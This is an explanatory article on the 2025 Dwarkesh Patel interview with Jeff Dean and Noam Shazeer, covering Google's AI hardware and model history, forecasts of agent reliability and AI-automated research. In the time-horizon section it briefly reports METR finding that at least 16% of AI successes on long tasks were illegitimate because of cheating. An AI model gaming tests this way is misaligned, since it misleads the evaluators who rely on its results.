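# Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025

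## The two engineers and the systems they built at Google

Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer are American computer scientists who spent most of their working lives at Google, where they helped build its search engine, data centre software and AI. On 12 February 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with researchers, published a conversation with them that lasts two and a quarter hours. Much of it covers the history of their field, including chips, translation software and a neural network that found cats on YouTube. The rest is about the future of AI, which both men expected to improve quickly, partly because AI systems would start to speed up AI research. Patel pressed them on what would happen if that process went wrong.

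In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel introduces his guests as two of the three co-leads of Gemini, Google's family of language models. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and one that does this well enough can also write, answer questions and code. Patel and his guests must have recorded the conversation in the second half of December 2024, about eight weeks before its release. Dean mentions that 15,000 people attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, "last week", and that Google had released its Deep Research tool about a week before. NeurIPS ended on 15 December that year, and Deep Research came out on 11 December.

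Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026, according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026). Dean left Google that August to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific and engineering experiments, according to *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years* (Ramesh, 2026).

Dean joined Google in mid-1999, when it had about 25 employees. *Jeffrey Dean*, his page on Google's research site, lists his work there: five generations of the search system, then MapReduce, which spreads one computation over many machines, and in 2011 the founding of Google Brain, the company's neural network group. Shazeer arrived at the end of 2000, after sending in a résumé on a whim. He planned to stay until he had enough money to work on AI for as long as he liked. Google gave every newcomer a mentor, and Shazeer's was Dean. By his own count, Shazeer has joined the company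 every twelve years, in 2000, 2012 and 2024. He left in 2021 to start a chatbot company, and the licensing deal that brought him back was worth $2.7 billion, according to *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), a profile from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

### From a thesis to a table of phrases

A neural network performs many simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, called parameters, adds the results and passes an output to the next layer. To train the network, a program runs an example through it, measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The backwards step is called backpropagation, and in 1990 Dean, then an undergraduate, wrote his thesis on how to divide it among 32 processors.

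Dean compared two ways to train a neural network on parallel processors. In one, every processor holds a copy of the whole network and works through its own share of the examples. In the other, each processor holds a different part of the network, and the examples pass from one to the next, as on an assembly line. Engineers now call these data parallelism and model parallelism, and still train large models with both. Before Dean, Zhang, McKenna and colleagues had run backpropagation on 64,000 much simpler processors, as they described in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2* (1989). Synced's *Jeff Dean’s 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018) gives the length of the thesis as eight pages, while Dean remembers four, plus 30 pages of C code.

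Dean thought 32 processors would be enough to train really good networks. He told Patel that he turned out to need about a million times more computation, which Moore's law supplied by around 2010. But Moore's law accounts for only part of the increase, since doubling speed every 18 months for twenty years gives a factor of about 10,000. The rest came from buying more machines. The network that Google trained in 2012 ran on 16,000 processor cores, 500 times as many as Dean had in 1990. Multiplying the two factors gives five million.

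In between, both men worked on language models that did not use neural networks. Shazeer's 2001 spelling corrector ran in the memory of a single machine. Dean tested it with the worst misspellings he could think of, and it turned "scrumbled uggs Bundict" into "scrambled eggs benedict". To do that, a program has to estimate which phrases people are likely to write, which is what a language model does.

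The 2007 system did the same job for translation, on a far larger scale. Google's translation team, under Franz Och, had won an annual contest in which entrants got 500 sentences on a Monday and had to return them in English that Friday. (Dean calls it a DARPA contest, while Schwenk (2008) describes Google's entries as submissions to evaluations by NIST, the US standards institute. Both are probably right, since DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded much of that research.) Dean asked when the team's system would launch. Och said it couldn't, because it took 12 hours to translate a sentence.

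The delay came from how such systems worked. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, the patent application on the new design, explain that a statistical translator looks for the English sentence *e* that gives the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*),

where *f* is the foreign sentence. The second factor is the chance that *e* would translate into *f*. The first is the chance that anyone would write *e* at all, and it comes from the language model. The translator tries out a huge number of candidate phrasings and needs a figure from the language model for each.

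That model was a table of n-gram counts. An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, usually words or parts of words. Google counted runs of up to five words, while most systems of the day counted runs of two or three. Suppose that "I really like this" occurs 1,000 times on the web and "I really like this restaurant" occurs 17 times. The model scores "restaurant" after "I really like this" at 17 ÷ 1,000, or 0.017. If the five-word phrase never occurs, the program drops the first word, looks up "really like this restaurant", and multiplies the result by a penalty. The team called this Stupid Backoff. The scores are not proper probabilities, since they need not add up to one, but the program can compute them directly from the counts, which makes the work easy to divide among machines.

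In Dean's telling, the contest system made 100,000 separate reads from disk for each word. A disk took about 10 milliseconds to find a piece of data, so a word would take some 17 minutes and a sentence of 43 words would take 12 hours. Dean worked with the team for two or three months on a compressed version of the table that fit in the memory of 200 machines. The translator could then do all 100,000 lookups for a word in parallel. This cut the time for a sentence from 12 hours to about 100 milliseconds, a factor of 432,000.

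*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007), the paper on the system, confirms Dean's memory of the size of the data. It reports using up to 2 trillion tokens, which gave up to 300 billion n-grams. Dean's own page describes the result as "300 billion parameter language models", which makes the system sound bigger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 neural model, with its 175 billion parameters. That description is generous, because each entry in a table of counts records one phrase and doesn't help with similar ones. A million sightings of "I really like this restaurant" would not change the count for "I really enjoy this café". When Patel suggested that the 2007 model was the start of today's paradigm, Shazeer replied that he never felt n-gram models would become artificial intelligence. He was won over by the early neural language models, which worked on the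 same problem of giving a probability for every possible next word. He calls it the best problem in the world, because it is simple to state, the web supplies nearly endless examples with the right answer attached, and a program that solved it really well could do pretty much anything.

### Cats, and a chip for multiplying

Google Brain's first well-known result was in image recognition. The team trained a network on 10 million random, unlabelled frames from YouTube videos to compress each image and then reconstruct it. One unit in the top layer came to respond to cats' faces and little else, and others responded to human faces or the backs of pedestrians. When the team then trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in some 20,000 categories, it beat the previous best result by a wide margin.

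Dean's figures here are slightly off. He remembers 2,000 computers with 16,000 cores and a relative improvement of 60%. In the 2012 paper, whose first author was Quoc Le, the 16,000 cores were on 1,000 machines and the relative improvement was 70%. The network classified 15.8% of the images correctly. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026), Le is now one of Dean's co-founders at Discovery Loop. Dean estimates that the network was about 50 times bigger than any before it, and because it worked better, he concluded at the time that they should keep making networks bigger.

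Dean says that for years programmers could get much faster hardware just by waiting 18 months, but ordinary processors were no longer improving as quickly. Google therefore designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for the kind of arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network's computation. The first version handled only inference, which means running a trained model to get answers; later versions also handle training. According to Dean's page, the first TPU delivered 30 to 80 times the performance per watt of the CPUs and GPUs of its day, a figure Google measured on its own workloads.

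Shazeer explains that so large a gain was possible because algorithms are following the hardware. He says arithmetic now takes very few resources, while moving data takes comparatively many, and deep learning took off because it does a lot of arithmetic for each unit of data moved.

The operation in question is matrix multiplication. Take two square tables of numbers with N rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, and each entry takes N multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole job needs about 2N³ operations. The data consist of the two tables going in and the one coming out, 3N² numbers in all. The chip therefore performs

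2N³ ÷ 3N² = 2N/3

operations for each number it moves. With N at 1,000 that is about 670. Adding the same two tables, by comparison, takes one operation for every three numbers moved, and looking something up in a table takes next to none.

If a chip can fetch a billion numbers a second from memory, it can use about 300 million operations a second for addition, and any further arithmetic units would sit idle. The same chip can use 670 billion operations a second when it multiplies large matrices. A general-purpose processor gives most of its area to other things, such as caches and the circuits that handle what Dean calls "a twisty pile of C++ code". Shazeer describes the TPU as the recognition of a missed opportunity, because chips had very few arithmetic units and their area could be filled with more. The first TPU had 65,536 multipliers, according to the 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and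 many colleagues.

The first TPU could fit so many multipliers because they worked on 8-bit integers, whereas scientific computing traditionally stores a number in 64 bits. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so engineers first have to round every weight to the nearest of 256 steps, which they call quantizing. An 8-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, so the same connection delivers four times as many per second. The circuit that multiplies two integers also grows roughly with the square of their length, so about sixteen 8-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. Going from 8 bits to 4 leaves only 16 values, but it doubles how many numbers the connection delivers and roughly quadruples how many multipliers fit. By the time of the interview, people were running models at 4 bits, and some were trying two bits or one.

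Low-precision arithmetic introduces rounding error. Neural networks tolerate a surprising amount of it, but nobody knew in advance how much. Dean admits that when Google designed the first TPU, it was not quite sure 8 bits would be enough. It had some early evidence and built the whole chip around 8-bit arithmetic.

This is why Shazeer argues that one group has to make both decisions. The people who write the algorithms will say they don't want low precision, since it adds risk and is irritating to work with. Chip designers asked what they want to build will ask the people who write the algorithms, so the chip never gets built, even though each group's answer is sensible. Only someone who can weigh the loss in accuracy against the gain in speed can make the trade. Dean says more bluntly that quantization is irritating, but your model will be three times faster, "so you're going to have to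 deal."

The claim that "the algorithms are following the hardware" is about half right as history, and Dean immediately qualified it. He pointed out that CPUs and GPUs were not especially well suited to deep learning, and that Google turned to better-suited chips only after it had reason to. The cat network ran on ordinary processors, years before there was a TPU. So the algorithm came first, then a chip to suit it, then algorithms that suited the chip even better. Patel also asked what AI would look like if memory had become cheap instead of arithmetic. Dean thought there would be a lot more lookups into very large memories. He had built such a system himself, since the 2007 translation system made 100,000 lookups per word and did hardly any arithmetic.

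### The two papers of 2017

The Transformer is the best evidence for Shazeer's view. Earlier neural networks for text read one token at a time, and each step had to wait for the previous one. Each step multiplied an N-by-N matrix by a single column of numbers, which takes 2N² operations on about N² numbers, or two operations per number moved. Shazeer says a modern chip needs hundreds to stay busy. Training on many texts at once helps, but each step still has to wait for the one before it.

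The Transformer removes the wait. Each token can draw on all the others in view through a mechanism called attention. The network computes how relevant every other token is to this one and mixes in information from each in proportion. During training, it can do this for all the tokens of a passage at once, so a thousand columns go through the table together and the work becomes the big matrix multiplication that the hardware is good at. The drawback is that the number of pairs of tokens grows with the square of the text's length. The Transformer didn't require a TPU. Shazeer and his seven co-authors trained their models on a single machine with eight Nvidia GPUs, which are also full of arithmetic units.

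Patel calls Shazeer the person most responsible for the current AI revolution. "Attention Is All You Need" lists its eight authors as equal contributors, in random order, and Shazeer says the idea felt as if it was in the air. Attention and networks with searchable memory already existed. Dean describes the idea as "partially in the air". He says a new result usually takes a few existing ideas and one missing piece that somebody has to supply.

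Earlier in 2017, Shazeer, Dean and others had published a paper on the mixture of experts, a model divided into many sub-networks, called experts. A small extra network, the router, picks a few experts to process each token, so the model can hold far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Shazeer remembers using one or two thousand experts and easily seeing what some of them did, such as one that received words for cylindrical objects. The paper reports tests with up to 131,072 experts, far more than he remembers. Results improved up to 65,536 experts but were worse at 131,072.

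This design fits the hardware less neatly, since it saves arithmetic, which the chip does quickly, and adds parameters, which have to sit in memory. The chip reads all the experts because it handles a large batch of requests together, and nearly every expert is needed by at least one token in the batch. Shazeer warned that people often misunderstand this and imagine that the chip can skip the experts it isn't using. With 2,000 experts, four of them active for each token, a batch of 4,000 tokens gives each expert an average of eight tokens, or 16 operations per weight fetched. Reaching 300 operations would require a batch of 75,000 tokens, which a company with Google's traffic can fill. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture of experts, and Dean wanted to take the idea further, towards models made of parts that separate teams could develop.

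### The late chatbot and the open paper

Google had all this by 2017, but OpenAI reached the public first, with ChatGPT in November 2022. When Patel asked why, Dean said that Google already had a chatbot, Meena, and that many employees at home during the pandemic enjoyed talking to it over lunch. But Google judged it as a search company would. Search should ideally be right every time, and Meena made things up. It could also be offensive. Dean said Google "didn't quite appreciate" how useful such a program could be for things that nobody would ask a search engine, such as drafting a note to the vet or summarising a text. He said that "maybe" it should have come out earlier.

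Dean's account is plausible and fairly candid, but it leaves out the explanation outsiders often gave, that a chatbot threatened Google's search advertising business. Shazeer, who was sitting next to him, did not answer the question. According to 虎嗅网, Shazeer had pushed for Meena's release, could not get approval, and left in 2021 out of frustration with Google's controls. If so, at least one senior person at Google appreciated Meena's usefulness, and the obstacle was whoever had to approve its release.

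The other question was whether Google should have kept the Transformer to itself, given how much of its competitors' market value rests on it. Shazeer did not regret publishing. He said the world's wealth is not fixed, and he expects AI to increase it by orders of magnitude. He also said Google probably needed to see how large the opportunity was, which often becomes clear from what other companies do. That is consistent with the Meena story, in which Google recognized the value of its own work only after a competitor demonstrated it.

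Still, Google now publishes less, as Shazeer himself said. Dean said that Google might not publish a technique it considers critical. It puts others into a product before publishing a paper, as it did with the low-light photography in its Pixel phones, and sometimes leaves out details. It publishes the rest openly. The fixed-pie argument would apply to the critical techniques as much as to the Transformer, so Google has evidently stopped relying on it for those techniques.

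Secrecy would have worked only for a time anyway, because people take ideas with them when they leave. All eight people who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023. Shazeer came back and then left again, and 虎嗅网 reports that he now heads architecture research at OpenAI.

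## What they expected the next models to do

Dean told Patel that a model in late 2024 could break a complicated problem into five or ten steps, and might get a ten-step problem entirely right 80% of the time. He expected models two or three generations later to handle 100 to 1,000 steps and get the whole problem right 90% of the time. Gemini 2 had just come out when he said this. Google has since released Gemini 4, two generations later, so the earliest point in his forecast has arrived.

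This jump would require far fewer errors per step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, steps fail independently and nobody corrects mistakes, a problem of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Dean's starting point, an 80% chance of completing 10 steps, means an error rate of about 2.2% per step. To complete 100 steps correctly 90% of the time, a model would need an error rate of about 0.1%, and for 1,000 steps about 0.01%. At 2.2%, it would complete 100 steps correctly 11% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in five billion attempts.

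Self-correction makes these targets much easier to reach. A model that makes mistakes on 2.2% of steps but catches just over 95% of them meets the 100-step target, and one that catches 99.5% meets the 1,000-step target. If each round of checking finds 80% of the remaining mistakes, two rounds find 96% and four find 99.8%. But rounds of checking aren't independent either. A model that has misread its instructions will probably approve work based on that misreading, and checking can't undo some mistakes, such as an email already sent. Programming suits self-correction unusually well, because a bad program often crashes or fails a test.

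### Steps, hours and office work

Dean didn't define a step, so nobody can test his forecast directly. The nearest substitute comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists each model's time horizon, the length of task the model is expected to complete with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR measures length by how long a human expert would take.

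If the steps are independent, Dean's improvement would make the horizon 21 to 212 times longer, or 4.4 to 7.7 doublings. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023. At that pace, models would reach the 100-step target in July 2026 and the 1,000-step target in September 2027. Dean's expectation therefore roughly matches the trend, whether or not he had it in mind.

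The horizons did grow quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success in August 2025, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that was much too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). The 95% interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

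But Dean wanted 90% reliability, and the record on reliability is weaker. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, whereas it would have been 44 if failures came at a constant rate per minute of work. Some short tasks are evidently hard for reasons other than length, so a longer horizon doesn't make a model reliable on every shorter task. According to Metavert, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has stayed roughly constant as models improved.

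METR's time horizon figures need some care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. On review, METR also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours illegitimate because of cheating.

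Work that a program can't grade is harder for the models. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's abilities. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next set of tests, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work.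 Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the harshest comparison. He converted benchmark scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI, which was about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as the one at Google, which was about 9 minutes. If a step takes a minute, these internal horizons match the level Dean described for models in 2024.

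That is probably too pessimistic. The conversion from benchmark scores is unreliable, and some requests inside a company may be impossible. If one in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, models may have reached the lower end of Dean's range on software tasks with automatic tests, and they appear to be well short of it on ordinary work.

### A hundred times cheaper than a paperback

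Checking takes computation, and Shazeer expected much of the near-term progress to come from using more of it while the model answers. This is inference-time compute, and he argued from its price. Take a giant model that performs a trillion operations per token, which he said was more than most people were using, at 10⁻¹⁸ dollars per operation:

10¹² × $10⁻¹⁸ = $10⁻⁶ per token,

or a million tokens per dollar. A cheap paperback gives you about 10,000 tokens per dollar, so reading the model's output is 100 times cheaper. Shazeer put a customer support agent at 10,000 times the model's price, and a software engineer, doctor or lawyer at a million times or more.

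The numbers are reasonable as rough estimates. At Shazeer's price, a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second costs $3.60 an hour, roughly the rent of a high-end AI chip at the time. A million times the model's price is a dollar per token, which matches the cost of an engineer who earns $100 an hour and finishes ten lines of code in that hour. The main flaw is that Shazeer's price is for a fully busy chip, and chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. The argument still works at a higher price, because an answer of 1,000 tokens costs a tenth of a cent and plenty of people would pay ten cents for a better one.

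A model can use the extra computation to reason for longer or to try several solutions. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time, but the user benefits only if something can identify a correct one. Dean cited Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that learning and search benefit most from more computation. He wanted a dial that users could turn up for important problems and down for simple ones, such as one plus one.

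He added that Google's experiments gave better answers with ten times the compute, but that he wanted a bigger improvement for the money. OpenAI's results that same December illustrate the problem. Its reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of about five percentage points for every tenfold increase.

Since then, developers have got more out of the extra tokens by training models to reason. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to right answers. Newsroom America credits this with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The time horizons fit that account, rising from 1 hour 32 minutes with o3 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 less than a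 year later. Better base models also contributed, so inference-time compute doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Dean expected some of this work to move into the background. He imagined a system that works on its own for ten minutes and asks the user a question halfway through, and a user running 20 such tasks at once. The notes to a later interview with him, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, mention "50 AI interns".

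### A small model that guesses ahead

Longer reasoning makes it more urgent to generate tokens cheaply. A Transformer has to write one token at a time, unlike in training, so the chip reads the model's weights from memory for a single token and most of its multipliers sit idle. Dean described a way round this that uses a second, much smaller model to draft the text:

1. The small model writes the next four tokens, one at a time.
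2. The big model processes all four in one pass and works out which token it would have written at each position.
3. The program keeps the guesses up to the first disagreement, where it uses the big model's token instead.
4. The small model starts again from there.

If the big model accepts the first three guesses and rejects the fourth, one pass produces four tokens, including one from the big model itself. If it accepts each guess 80% of the time, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average, again counting the big model's own. If the small model takes a twentieth as long to run, its four runs make each pass a fifth longer, and the text comes out 2.8 times faster.

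The output needn't get worse, because the big model accepts or replaces each token. Yaniv Leviathan and two colleagues at Google published the method in 2022 and measured speed-ups of two to three times. The method saves time because checking four tokens takes hardly longer than writing one when the chip has spare multipliers. A server that already handles a large batch of requests has fewer spare multipliers, so it gains less.

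Dean thought the growth of inference might also justify more specialised chips. Google moved in that direction in April 2025, when it announced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. It promoted Ironwood as a chip for the age of inference, although the chip can also train models.

### A model that grows in pieces

Dean's most ambitious proposal was to change how Google builds models. In the existing process, a team chooses the algorithms and the mix of training data, then trains the whole model at once. Adding more text in Southeast Asian languages may mean including less code, which improves the model's grasp of those languages but makes it worse at programming. Dean would rather have a small group train a module for those languages, or for the programming language Haskell, and attach it to the larger model, so that a hundred teams could work in parallel.

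Dean wanted a much less regular mixture of experts. In current models the experts are all the same size, and their paths merge again almost at once. In his design, the computation experts need would differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000, and some paths would run through many layers while others skipped them. The router would determine how much of the model to use, and the computation used for a question could vary by a factor of 10,000 or even a million. Heavily used experts would have several copies. An expert on Tahitian dance, which few people ask about, could be kept in slower memory.

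Dean would use distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, to keep the model from growing without limit. The small model learns the probabilities the large one gives every possible next token, which carry more information than the right answer alone. Each module would distil itself into a smaller copy. Google would then delete the large version, add new capacity, train that on what the small copy hadn't learned, and repeat. It could also distil the whole model for one task at any time. Shazeer wished distillation were faster, ideally an instant transfer from "a giant blob onto your phone".

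Modules could also keep data separate. A company could train one on its internal documents, and a person could have one for their email. The alternative is to put the documents in the model's context, the text it can draw on as it answers. Dean wanted that too, because a model has access to the exact text in its context, while training mixes facts together. He hoped that context could grow from the millions of tokens models could then handle to trillions. With ordinary attention, a million times more text means 10¹² times more pairs of tokens to compare. At the 10 kilobytes per token that Dean mentioned, a trillion tokens would fill 10 petabytes of memory. Shazeer estimated that a model can memorise about one fact per parameter, which takes far less memory.

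Shazeer liked the modular model but objected that the field was moving fast and researchers needed controlled experiments to decide what to build next. He said it is often best to train from scratch, because you can then compare one complete run with another. Dean replied that you could freeze a version of the model, swap a single module and compare the results. Shazeer quickly agreed and said this might even make research cheaper and faster.

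Dean's reply works for one module at a time but doesn't address modules that interfere with each other. Shazeer said elsewhere in the interview that improvements fail to combine about half the time. If a hundred teams each test their module against the same frozen version, somebody still has to test all hundred changes together.

Google had already built some of the software for such models. Pathways, which runs a computation across many chips, can update different parts of a model at different times and send each example along its own path. Google trained Gemini with Pathways, but Dean said the company wasn't using some of those capabilities yet. In a later talk to start-up founders, he still expected models to have specialised components, use varying amounts of computation and learn continuously, according to Sequoia's *LIVE*.

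Others have built parts of the idea. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released FlexOlmo, a mixture of experts in which separate organisations train experts on their own data, using a shared, frozen public model as a reference point. An organisation can later withdraw its expert. This is close to what Dean described, but on a small scale. The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which is much cruder than picking paths inside one model. There is no public sign that Google builds Gemini from independently trained modules, but it now publishes too little about its designs to rule this out.

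### Compute and GDP in 2030

When Patel asked how much computation the world would need by 2030, Dean multiplied several increases together. Each request might take 50, 100 or 1,000 times as much computation because the model would think for longer. Perhaps 10% or 20% of computer users had discovered chatbots, so wider and heavier use could multiply demand by another 10 to 100, and bigger models could multiply it by 10 to 100 again. Together, these estimates give an increase of between 5,000 and ten million times. Dean's running total was 100,000 to a million times.

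More spending alone can't deliver Dean's increase. The United States already spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment in them, according to the economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Even spending its entire GDP would multiply that by only 40. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) suggests that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, about 1.4 times the current share. Nearly all of Dean's increase would therefore have to come from cheaper computation. Dean concluded much the same, saying that chips and models designed together must become far more efficient.

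Shazeer imagined a personal assistant that gains 5 or 10 IQ points each time you double your spending on it, and asked whether you would rather pay $10 a day or $20 for a smarter one. For eight billion people, $10 a day comes to $29 trillion a year, about a quarter of world GDP at the time. That would be hard to afford, but Shazeer thought artificial engineers would "almost certainly" raise world GDP by two orders of magnitude. He expected that by then the world would probably also have unlimited energy, and millions to billions of robots to build data centres.

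Dean wasn't sure he completely agreed. He called it an interesting thought experiment and said getting even partway there would take a lot of computation.

His caution looks justified. To grow a hundredfold in six years, the economy would have to more than double every year. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would take 138 years. Furman estimates that the data centre boom has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market gains. The effect is small mainly because about three quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports, so some of the benefit shows up in other countries' GDP.

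Furman's estimate covers the demand that AI creates as companies build data centres and shareholders spend their gains, whereas Shazeer was talking about what AI would produce. Furman also sees signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far, and think the recent pickup in US productivity probably has older causes. Shazeer could reply that growth driven by artificial engineers would start slowly and then accelerate, but with four years left and almost none of the increase visible yet, world output would now have to triple every year.

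## How they expected AI to speed up AI research

The first job Shazeer and Dean had in mind for Shazeer's artificial engineers was building better AI. Patel described how that might compound. Each Gemini model takes far more computation than the one before, which ought to make progress harder. But if Gemini 3 can invent and test new designs, Gemini 4 becomes easier to build and will be a better inventor than Gemini 3. In this research feedback loop, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which speed it up further.

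Dean thought there was plenty to improve this way. He said the gains between model generations come partly from hardware and scale, but "equally and perhaps even more so" from algorithms, model design and the mix of training data. Software can search for improvements to the last three without a new data centre.

### Two chances in a hundred

Google's researchers already ran the cycle by hand, and Dean wanted to automate it. It goes roughly like this:

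1. A researcher proposes a change to the model and writes the code to try it.
2. The researcher tests the change at about a thousandth of full scale.
3. If it looks promising, the team tries it at medium scale and then larger.
4. The team combines the changes that survive and checks that they still work together.
5. The ones that do go into the next full-sized model.

Dean hoped to give a language model a research paper, ask for a variation on its idea, and get back experimental code that he could review and run. He thought a lot of progress towards this was plausible within a year or two. Small experiments were already quick. Shazeer's dream was to wake up with an idea, code it and have the first results the same day. Dean said a test might take an hour or two instead of two weeks.

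Most ideas fail, though. Shazeer said that in machine learning an idea that is "just certain to work" has a 2% chance of working, if you're brilliant. A hundred independent tries would then produce two successes on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87.

Since about half of all improvements fail to combine with the others, on average only one of the two would reach the next model, and the chance that at least one does falls to 63%. With a thousand tries, about ten would reach it.

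The real odds are probably worse. A hundred ideas from one language model may be variations on three or four, so they aren't independent. Small tests can also let bad ideas through. Suppose a test passes every good idea, but also 5% of the bad ones. If 20 out of 1,000 ideas are good, all 20 pass along with 49 bad ones, so most of the ideas that pass are bad. A second test at medium scale with the same error rate would cut the 49 to two or three, which is a good reason to test at several sizes.

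All this testing uses a lot of computation. Dean suggested vetting 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale. If "scale" means computation, that would take as much as 100 full-sized training runs. Shazeer wasn't worried, and said a top lab probably had a million times as much compute as it took to train the Transformer. That is about right. The larger of the original Transformers trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, and the best chips of 2024 were roughly 100 times as fast, so a million such runs would take 80,000 of them three and a half days. But training runs have grown too, and a thousandth of a leading one in 2024 used more than a thousand times as much computation as training the Transformer.

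For a different estimate, Patel supposed that the world's 10,000 or so AI researchers together have a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough as big as the Transformer, and that automation makes that community a thousand times larger. "A breakthrough a day?" asked Dean. Those assumptions imply about two a week. Shazeer said "Maybe", and that it sounded potentially good.

Research rarely scales so well. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If ideas in AI also get harder to find, some of the automated effort will be needed just to keep progress at its old speed.

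### The parts that stay slow

Shazeer said "the one thing that doesn't speed up is experiments at the largest scale." A lab runs each of these only once, then puts brilliant people in a room to work out why some things are going well and others aren't.

Neither man said how much of the cycle these runs take up. Assume it is 30%, and that automation makes everything else 100 times faster. The new cycle takes

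0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 100 = 0.307

of the old time, so the whole is only about 3.3 times faster. A one-year cycle would shrink to just under four months, and the full-sized runs would account for all but two and a half days of that. Making the other work a thousand times faster would hardly help. Programmers call this Amdahl's law.

Dean's answer was more and better hardware. More chips shorten a training run, as do algorithms that need less computation, so the 30% could fall. But labs have often used such gains to train bigger models instead.

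Better hardware takes even longer to arrive. Dean said that 150 people spend 12 to 18 months designing a chip, and then TSMC, the manufacturer in Taiwan, takes three to five months to make it. The most advanced chips take longest to make because they have more layers of metal. If design takes 18 months and manufacturing takes four, designing the chip a hundred times faster would make the whole process about five times faster, cutting it from 22 months to a little over four.

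Dean wanted a few people and an automated search to do the work of 150 people. He also saw a side benefit in shortening the time a chip takes to reach Google's data centres, which forces the company to guess two to two and a half years ahead which algorithms will matter. If it had to guess only six to nine months ahead, it could build much more specialised chips.

Patel imagined one jump in capability taking two years, the next six months, then three months, then one. He accepted that if every jump needed a new chip, each would take at least three to five months because of manufacturing time. Dean and Shazeer pointed out that new algorithms don't have to wait for new chips, since they can run on the ones Google already has.

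### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google had started to automate chip design years earlier, with a system now called AlphaChip. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, including Dean, described it in *Nature* in 2021. It handles floorplanning, the step in which engineers arrange a chip's large blocks so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. After training on earlier chips, the program places a new chip's blocks one at a time and learns from a score for each finished layout. They reported that the program took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that took engineers months.

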